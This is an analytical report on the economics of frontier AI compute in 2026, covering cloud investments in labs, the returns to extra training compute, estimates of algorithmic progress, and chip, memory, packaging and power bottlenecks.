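*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the cloud company gains twice from these deals, because the lab spends the investment on the company's servers and the company's shares in the lab gain value with each funding round. If Amazon invested $5 billion in a lab that spent it all on Amazon's cloud division, AWS, Amazon would hold $5 billion of shares, and providing the service would cost it about $3.1 billion. This estimate uses AWS's operating margin of about 39% in the third quarter of 2026. In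 April 2026, when Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, its stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026).

However, the discount disappears when AWS is full, because Amazon could have sold the same servers to another customer at full price. Anthropic also doesn't currently depend on its investors to pay its bills. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. The investors' money matters more for the future, because it makes the companies that have to build the data centres more confident that Anthropic can honour contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

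These deals have probably kept more competitors at the frontier, since OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have matched Google's compute from their own early revenue. But the deals also make it more expensive for new labs to join them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, while the next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $71 billion. These are face values, which include amounts the buyers may never use. Even so, a new lab would need an enormous backer to get comparable capacity. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that open models and rented servers make it easier to start an AI company, but this mostly helps companies below the frontier.

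The labs are now less tied to individual cloud companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business in late 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2026) and its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in April 2026. It keeps a licence to the models until 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. Amazon and Microsoft have now each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither depends on one lab winning. That should make these two companies, at least, less afraid of backing the loser.

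Anthropic still sees a danger in depending on its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic is now arranging its own data centres through outside partners, with lease payments of $125 billion over five years.

### The case for demand

Cloud sales are growing about as fast as we would expect if customers were driving the spending. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The three largest providers all grew quickly.

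| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Growth on the year | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | | |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 36% | 24% |

The rising margins at AWS and Google Cloud, calculated from Haranas's figures, are especially good evidence that these companies haven't built too much. If they had, they would have had to cut prices to fill their servers, and their margins would have fallen. These margins somewhat overstate how profitable the companies are, because a data centre's cost starts to reduce reported profit only once the site is in use, and much of the recent spending has gone into sites that aren't finished.

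Executives at Google, Amazon and Microsoft say they could sell more computing power if they had it. Pichai said in April that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher with more computing power, CoStar reports. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in February that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it, according to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech’s $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026). In October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork led Anthropic to seek more computing power.

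Cloud companies also have large backlogs of work that customers have ordered but not yet received. Google Cloud's backlog reached $514 billion in the second quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Alphabet 2Q26*), and AWS's was about $578 billion at the end of September. At current sales rates, that is about four years of revenue for Google Cloud and three for AWS.

The backlogs are weaker evidence than the sales. OpenAI and Anthropic could account for up to 43% of the AWS backlog, since their contracts with Amazon have a combined face value of $248 billion, and Amazon has invested in both. The labs are in turn guessing what their own customers will want. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future business under contract in June, while its minimum payments to the three cloud companies come to $276 billion. Most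 of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage at short notice.

### Telling rivalry from demand

Fear of rivals and growing demand both lead companies to build more while every data centre is full, so it is hard to tell which is driving their spending. If capacity began to sit idle, a company following demand would cut its orders, while one that feared its rivals would keep building even as its prices and margins fell. That would be the clearest test of the two explanations, but the large cloud companies have not had idle capacity since the boom began.

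Some companies supply compute to their competitors, which is evidence that demand helps explain the spending. Google sells its TPUs to Anthropic, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. These companies would have a strong reason to keep their chips for themselves if they thought the lab with the most compute would take nearly the whole market, but they seem to value the revenue more.

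Fear of missing the next major technology fits Meta's spending better than cloud demand does. Meta has no cloud business like those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so it can't be building for a backlog of outside orders. Yet it raised its spending plan for 2026 by about as much as Google and Amazon did. Higher component prices explain part of the increase, and better AI may also help Meta sell advertising.

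Anthropic's position on slowing down also fits the payoff table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. This is about the pace of development more than the size of budgets, but it is the position of a company that would accept joint restraint and fears holding back alone.

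How the labs use their compute may be the most useful evidence. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development. Anthropic needs better models partly because customers want them and partly because a rival might offer them first. Amazon receives the same payment either way and records it as demand. If the labs use half to two-thirds of their AWS contracts for research, as their recent habits suggest, research would make up roughly 20–30% of the AWS backlog. Some of the demand that cloud companies are building for therefore comes from rivalry between the labs.

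## How much capability does extra spending buy?

A developer that doubles the compute behind a frontier model gets about two to four months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. Labs that compete on spending therefore pay a great deal for a short lead. Even so, a few months can be valuable if the product becomes good enough in that time for customers to find it useful.

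### What a doubling is worth in months

Training compute for frontier models grows about 5× a year. A developer that multiplies its compute by m gets early what the trend would have delivered later, and the time it gains is

**months gained = 12 × ln m ÷ ln g**

where g is the yearly growth factor of the trend. For a doubling, m is 2 and g is 5, so the gain is 12 × 0.69 ÷ 1.61, or 5.2 months.

That figure overstates the lead in capability, because rivals improve their methods as well as adding compute. With methods improving 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year, and the same doubling gives a lead of only 3.1 months. The table gives the gain in months for several increases in compute.

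| Increase in training compute | Counting compute only (5× a year) | With methods improving 3× a year | With methods improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, from a more efficient chip | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60%, from paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Doubling | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Tenfold | 17.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |

On the middle estimate, a chip that is 20% more efficient puts a developer about 25 days ahead if it spends the whole saving on more training. If designers achieved an extra 20% every year beyond the usual improvement in chips, effective compute would grow 18× a year instead of 15×, and progress would be about 7% faster for as long as that continued. A single improvement gives a fixed lead, which lasts until rivals get a similar chip.

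The calculation assumes that the developer has enough data and staff to use the extra compute, that methods improve at the same rate whatever the developer spends, and that prices stay the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. At prices 30% higher, doubling spending buys only 54% more compute, which is worth less than two months.

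### Compute or better methods?

The usual figure of 3× a year for progress in methods comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The compute used for training grew about ten-millionfold over roughly the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for about 60% of the progress.

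Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute individually. Together, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers.

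However, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the same curves to the large training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found with Chinchilla account for 88% of that gain, and both help more in larger runs. This is a long extrapolation, since the 2023 runs used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM experiments.

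Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran a similar experiment with more recent methods in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 44, but the combined gain they measured was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found a smaller combined gain, 7.9-fold, than the 21.7-fold they got by multiplying the individual gains. Estimates that multiply separate improvements together are therefore likely to be too high.

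Studies of finished models give much larger estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and used it to estimate a gain of 6× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Unlike the small experiments, that guess covers the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

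The next table combines each estimate with 5× growth in compute.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share of progress | Value of doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 78% | 4.0 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 68% | 3.5 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 59% | 3.1 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 47% | 2.4 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 41% | 2.1 months |

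The estimates of yearly gain vary by more than a factor of six, but the value of a doubling varies by only a factor of two. The two lowest figures probably understate progress at the frontier, because small experiments miss gains that appear only in large runs.

Evidence from office work falls in the middle. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much time language models saved people on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. It attributes about 56% of the improvement to more compute and 44% to everything else, including users learning to work with the models.

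Better methods also make finished models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that these methods lowered the price of a fixed level of ability about 3× a year in 2024 and 2025, more than better hardware did. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines one estimate based on prices with three based on training and gets 2.5× a year.

### Why the two are hard to separate

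Researchers usually estimate how much progress came from compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Compute and methods have both improved steadily for years, so a small error in estimating the contribution of one causes an error in the estimate for the other. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 analysis may overstate the growth rate by up to nine times, because it assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time.

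Comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving came from one month of progress, methods would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. The saving probably arose because OpenAI already had better methods than xAI.

Some compute also goes uncounted. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks very efficient only because someone has already paid to train the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the compute.

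Finding better methods itself takes compute. Researchers have to test ideas in fairly large runs, because many changes that help small models do nothing for big ones, and some may help only at a size that nobody has tried. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists a shortage of compute for experiments among the things that could hold back better methods. If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, part of what looks like a gain from discovering it also came from spending on larger runs.

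Data is the main reason to think that methods could advance without much more compute. Patel and Han found that better text produced larger gains than better recipes did, and that most of the gains from text came from choosing and filtering it more carefully. But they suspect that filtering helps small models more than large ones, and the supply of text to filter is limited.

### Where the labs' compute goes

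The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of the model's development cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had published their accounts in order to go public. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Cost of final runs |
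|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models they never released. The shares are rough, and MiniMax's, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models. They are also shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation.

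These figures suggest that the central calculation overstates the value of large training runs. In 2024 OpenAI could have doubled the compute in its final runs by spending about 10% more on R&D compute. If that alone had brought three months of progress, it would have been a bargain, yet OpenAI spent nine-tenths of the money on other work. It presumably expected at least as much from experiments, and a larger model would also have cost more to run for every user. Doubling training compute is more likely to bring three months of progress if the whole research budget doubles too.

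Total budgets are growing even faster than that. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's cloud bill was around $7 billion in 2025, just over 40% of OpenAI's. Its spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third.

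Even so, OpenAI's extra $34 billion does little more than keep its compute growing on trend. It raises spending to 3.1 times the earlier level, which would buy 4.7 times as much compute at the usual 1.49× yearly improvement in price-performance. Epoch AI expects compute to grow about 4× at both labs. If rivals are also growing at this pace, none of them gains a lead.

How long the labs can keep outgrowing the rest of the industry depends on how much of the world's compute they already use. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI brings the total to 20–30%, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta may have used another 15%. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that,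 their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's.

### What the capability scores show

Since reasoning models appeared, their best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI's data run from GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June 2026. Reasoning models also brought a one-time jump, as their trend line was already almost 5 points above the older one in September 2024.

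Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. On their scale, capability rises by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that scale and 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. Doubling compute therefore adds about 2.8 ECI points, and increasing it fivefold adds about 6.4.

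A 5× yearly increase in training compute would then explain a little under half of the recent rise of 14 points a year. The slope is uncertain, and estimates of this share from the study's three model families range from a third to 55%. To get 14 points a year from compute alone, developers would have to increase it 33-fold every year. The result roughly agrees with the central calculation, since 2.8 points is 2.4 months of progress at the recent pace.

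At the same slope, growth in compute would explain all of the 6 points a year that models without reasoning gained. Methods were also improving then, so compute can't explain quite all of the gain. Either the slope is too steep for frontier models or the compute behind the best released models grew by less than 5× a year.

The second possibility also applies to the recent period. Epoch AI, whose review of software progress gave the 10× estimate, observes that capabilities had kept rising for a year without much growth in training compute. If so, larger final runs explain well under half of the 14 points. Money may still have contributed, since the labs' total compute was growing about fourfold a year and they used most of their research compute for work other than final runs, including the experiments behind new methods.

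Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. But within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, and their models began to reason in writing and use more compute for each answer. The three measures also depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not trained their models for such conditions.

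Even the date of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Ho, Denain and colleagues got a similar date, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The scores clearly show the rise to 14 points a year, but not how much of it came from reasoning, reinforcement learning or larger research budgets.

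### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research non-profit METR. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

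In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve only through experiments that themselves need compute. In the long run, methods then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which leads to a simple rule:

**growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute**

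If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. The researchers checked one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, time horizons rose with training compute along nearly the same straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

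They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. That slowdown would delay AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

These dates are probably too late. The study assumed that time horizons double about every seven months, but on METR's updated tests they have doubled every 131 days since 2023, as Tadepalli reports. OpenAI's spending plans may have changed too. The rule is more useful than the dates, and it depends on whether progress in methods would slow with compute.

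The following table shows how much depends on that assumption. It starts from the 131-day doubling time. The middle column applies the rule, while the right-hand column assumes that methods keep improving at today's rate. For that column, methods account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, a share that Tadepalli takes from Whitfill and colleagues.

| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time if methods slow down too | Doubling time if methods keep their pace |
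|---|---|---|
| 5× (recent trend) | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 3× (labs grow only as fast as world compute did in 2025) | 6.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 1.49× (spending stays flat and chips keep improving) | 17 months | 7.3 months |
| None | No further growth | 9.4 months |

A moderate slowdown in spending growth would make little difference in either case. If spending stopped growing, progress would fall to either a quarter or about 60% of its present rate. The results of Gundlach and colleagues favour the lower figure, because most of the gains they measured needed ever larger training runs. The past year's progress favours the higher figure, because it came without much more training compute. But it is weak evidence about a real freeze in spending, since labs were rapidly adding compute for experiments at the time.

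Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to make up for scarce compute. Epoch AI points out that even if spending stayed flat, companies' stock of chips would keep growing for several years as they added new chips to the ones they already had.

### Diminishing returns or useful thresholds?

On the ECI, extra compute clearly brings diminishing returns, since each additional point takes about 28% more compute than the one before.

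Companies with far less money are also not very far behind. OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024 was 35 times the one MiniMax reported for a slightly later 12-month period. In February 2026 MiniMax released a model that scored 147 on the ECI, a score OpenAI's o3 had reached ten months earlier. By the central calculation, a company with 35 times the compute should be 16 months ahead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about four months behind the best American models when it came out. Followers can save by copying what works, and Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, apparently to train MiniMax's own models.

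Progress at the frontier also paused in the summer of 2026. No model released between early June and the end of August beat Claude Fable 5, although the trend implied a gain of 2 or 3 points. A pause this short is well within normal variation.

However, benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic value. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that each capability unit multiplies a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, by about 40. On their figures, doubling the training compute adds only 2.8 ECI points but lengthens the time horizon by about 54%. A customer may have little use for an agent until it can finish a whole job, so returns could be small for a long time and then suddenly become large.

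Anthropic's sales are the best evidence for this in 2026. Its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, mostly because of demand for agents that do coding and other work. Revenue had grown tenfold in 2025, or about 1.8-fold a quarter, so the 3.3-fold rise was a sharp acceleration. Over about the same period, its best ECI score rose only from 150 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. That was faster than the general trend, but not by nearly enough to explain the growth in sales.

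A capability threshold is a natural explanation for Anthropic's sales growth, because coding agents become far more useful when people no longer have to correct them at every step. But Anthropic also improved the products built around its models, and some of its new customers may have come from competitors. We can't separate these causes using sales data from one company.

Both views can be right for a lab deciding what to spend. Each doubling of compute adds a similar few months of progress, but the revenue from that progress depends on which jobs the next model can take over. Anthropic soon used money from its burst of sales to buy more chips, and its compute spending more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

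## What limits the build-out, and who else pays for it?

A lab can triple its compute spending in half a year, as Anthropic did, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company needs two to three years to build a chip factory and another one to two to bring it up to full output. Extra money therefore affects who gets this year's chips much more than how many there are.

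In 2025 chip packaging and memory were the scarcest supplies. By late 2026 the most advanced wafers were scarce too, and some customers had no finished building to put their chips in. AI companies compete with other buyers for memory and electricity, so the build-out also affects the price of cheap phones.

### From silicon wafer to finished chip

TSMC prints processors on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dozens of chips. In 2025 the leading AI chips used two generations of its technology, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre. The four largest AI chip designers took only about a ninth of the wafers made with these technologies, so they could still bid for more.

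That is getting harder because the newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin, all need the 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 3.8 million wafers of the two generations in 2025, of which only 1.4 million were 3-nanometre. If the four designers had needed the same number of wafers, all at 3 nanometres, they would have taken about 30% of the 3-nanometre supply.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation once it reaches the planned level, but it is making an exception for 3-nanometre chips. According to *台积电法说会* (张雅琦, 2026), TSMC's schedule as of October 2026 has a new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, starting volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, another in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Japan in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which is quicker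 but reduces the supply of older chips.

TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. Even so, Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

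The factories in turn need lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that advanced chips require. ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines for 2026. It plans 30% more for 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110. Memory makers buy the same machines, and by July customers had booked nearly all of the expanded capacity through 2027, Euronext reports.

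ASML is also trying to cut the time it takes to build each machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. If the same clean rooms could sustain that faster pace, output would rise by about 40%, enough for one year's planned increase but not two. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, but by October its finance chief described equipment supply as tight.

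HBM comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Their combined HBM sales rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and their supply is effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027. It also finds that HBM accounted for some $20 billion of the roughly $30 billion increase in the four big designers' spending on chip components in 2025. Each HBM stack sits on a base chip, and some base chips are now made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so memory and processors compete for some of the same wafers.

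TSMC then packages the processor and its memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a technique called CoWoS. The table shows industry estimates compiled by Epoch AI, with growth calculated from the midpoints.

| End of year | Packaging capacity (wafers per month) | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
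| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

### Which part was the bottleneck?

Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. The packaging shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, and the four designers' share of packaging capacity fell to 80–85%. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose, partly because they were building chips with more memory.

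Those shares, on which part of the argument rests, are weaker evidence than they appear because HBM and advanced packaging have few uses outside AI. AI chip designers would take most of the supply even if there were plenty. Customers' offers to finance SK Hynix's expansion are stronger evidence. A Micron executive also said in December 2025, according to Epoch AI, that he had not seen such a mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years.

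Packaging has since become scarce again. In July 2026, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology, EMIB, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3-nanometre wafers, the newer 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply. Amazon was getting more 3-nanometre capacity for its custom chips, while Nvidia and Apple still took the most. With memory also short, Epoch AI's finding for 2025 no longer describes the whole problem.

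### Why more money doesn't bring more chips at once

An AI chip needs every one of its parts, and it does no work until it has a building and power. The number that can start work in a year is therefore

**working chips = min(chips the wafers allow, chips the memory allows, chips the packaging allows, chips the sites allow)**

If there were enough wafers for 12 million chips, memory for 9 million, packaging for 10 million and sites for 11 million, only 9 million chips could be used. Buying 50% more memory would provide enough for 13.5 million, but packaging would then limit the total to 10 million, an increase of only 11%. This is why the bottleneck keeps moving and suppliers have to expand together.

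When supply can't grow, extra spending can raise prices instead of output. In July, TSMC's Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 67.7%, and he said he would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because his customers could not survive it. Part of a cloud company's larger budget therefore goes to higher memory prices rather than more chips.

Suppliers also have reasons to build less than their customers ask for. Wei believes that each customer gives him an honest forecast, but he told analysts, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Two cloud companies that expect to win the same business will both order chips for it. TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate of demand, which protects it from building unneeded factories but prolongs a shortage if the customers turn out to be right.

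New manufacturing processes take even longer. TSMC estimates that it takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high output. Its next major generation, A14, should reach volume production in 2028, and cloud companies' 2026 budgets, however large, will not bring that date forward by much.

### From finished chip to working data centre

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a customer can receive chips before it has anywhere to run them. Broadcom's Hock Tan gave this as a reason for his cautious sales forecast in September 2026, saying "We can ship significantly more," according to CRN. He expects Broadcom to ship about $350 billion of AI chips in two years, for data centres that will need 30 gigawatts, but some of those data centres may not be running by then.

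Tan's remark and Wei's account of a severe chip shortage can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because one customer may have an empty building while another has chips in storage. Tan also said that demand exceeded his forecast and that Broadcom was working to get more supply.

TSMC sent its own staff to check construction progress and power supply at American data centres, to find out how often chips sit in warehouses because sites aren't ready. In October it reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but it would also lose orders if unused chips piled up. Its check suggests that in late 2026 chips were still scarcer than sites ready to use them.

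Power remains a limit even as chips become more efficient. Leading AI chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, but Epoch AI finds that they also do about 40% more work per dollar. A billion dollars of new chips therefore draws roughly as much power as a billion dollars of old ones did, so doubling spending on chips roughly doubles the power needed to run them.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, packaging and memory as limits on the build-out, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects that developers won't build all of them.

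### How long can a training run last?

A developer that can't get more chips could train for longer on the ones it has, but only up to the limit of about nine months mentioned in the first section. A longer run has to start earlier to meet the same release date, so it uses older chips and methods.

If chips and methods improve at steady rates, the run that achieves the most effective compute by the release date lasts

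**months = 12 ÷ (ln h + ln a)**

where h is the yearly gain in computing power per dollar and a is the yearly gain from better methods. Epoch AI uses 1.35 for h and 3 for a, which gives 12 ÷ (0.30 + 1.10), or 8.6 months. A run of twice that length would have to start with chips and methods only 37% as good. Despite the extra time, it would end up with 26% less effective compute.

Epoch AI puts the limit at 6 to 14 months. The range is wide mostly because the rate of progress in methods is so uncertain. If methods improve 10× a year, Epoch AI's higher estimate from the last section, the formula gives only 4.6 months. But on the current trend, training runs already take about seven and a half months. So either methods are improving more slowly than 10× a year, or developers have found ways to avoid committing to everything at the start.

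With enough engineering work, a developer can add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for waiting. The calculation assumes smooth progress, but new chips and methods arrive in jumps. Epoch AI doubts that this changes the result much.

The shortage of chips matters more once training runs stop getting longer. To keep training compute growing at its recent rate, developers would then need 40% more computing power for their runs each year than they would otherwise. They could build larger clusters or spread a run over several sites, but both require more of the parts that are already scarce.

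### Is there enough compute to serve everyone?

Shortages also affect people who only want to use a finished model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's chips could produce and compared that with how much people might want.

In this hypothetical exercise, all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, run one model, Kimi K2.6. It has a trillion parameters and was then the most capable open model. Each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, and each request produces 1,000 tokens of output. The prompts are 8,000 tokens long for general use, 25,000 for typical coding agents and 128,000 for long agent sessions.

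Epoch AI then applied the same reasoning as the roofline formula to a rack of 72 GB200 chips. For short prompts, completing a batch of requests takes about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, while moving the data takes 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per user. The two can happen at the same time, so the slower one determines how long a batch takes. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic is slower, and adding users no longer raises total output.

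Real systems fall short of this ideal. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 benchmark runs, which implied that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. With this correction, a GB200 rack's estimated speed is about 400,000 output tokens per second with short prompts.

Epoch AI estimated demand from software engineers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. Meta's staff averaged around a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. If the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily matched these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

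The next table compares this with supply. The last two columns extend Epoch AI's growth rates, 3.4× a year for supply and about 10× for demand, from a common starting date.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Supply (output tokens per second) | Until the low demand estimate exceeds supply | Until the high demand estimate exceeds supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
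| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already exceeds it |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because Epoch AI assumed prompts of that length when it worked out what the engineers use. The result still ranges from five months to more than three years, so the exercise shows the direction much more reliably than the date.

Two omissions in Epoch AI's supply estimate roughly cancel out. The estimate covers chips that provide only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so including the rest might multiply supply by 2.5. But labs also need chips for research. If research took half of the total, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the remaining supply would be 1.25 times Epoch AI's figure.

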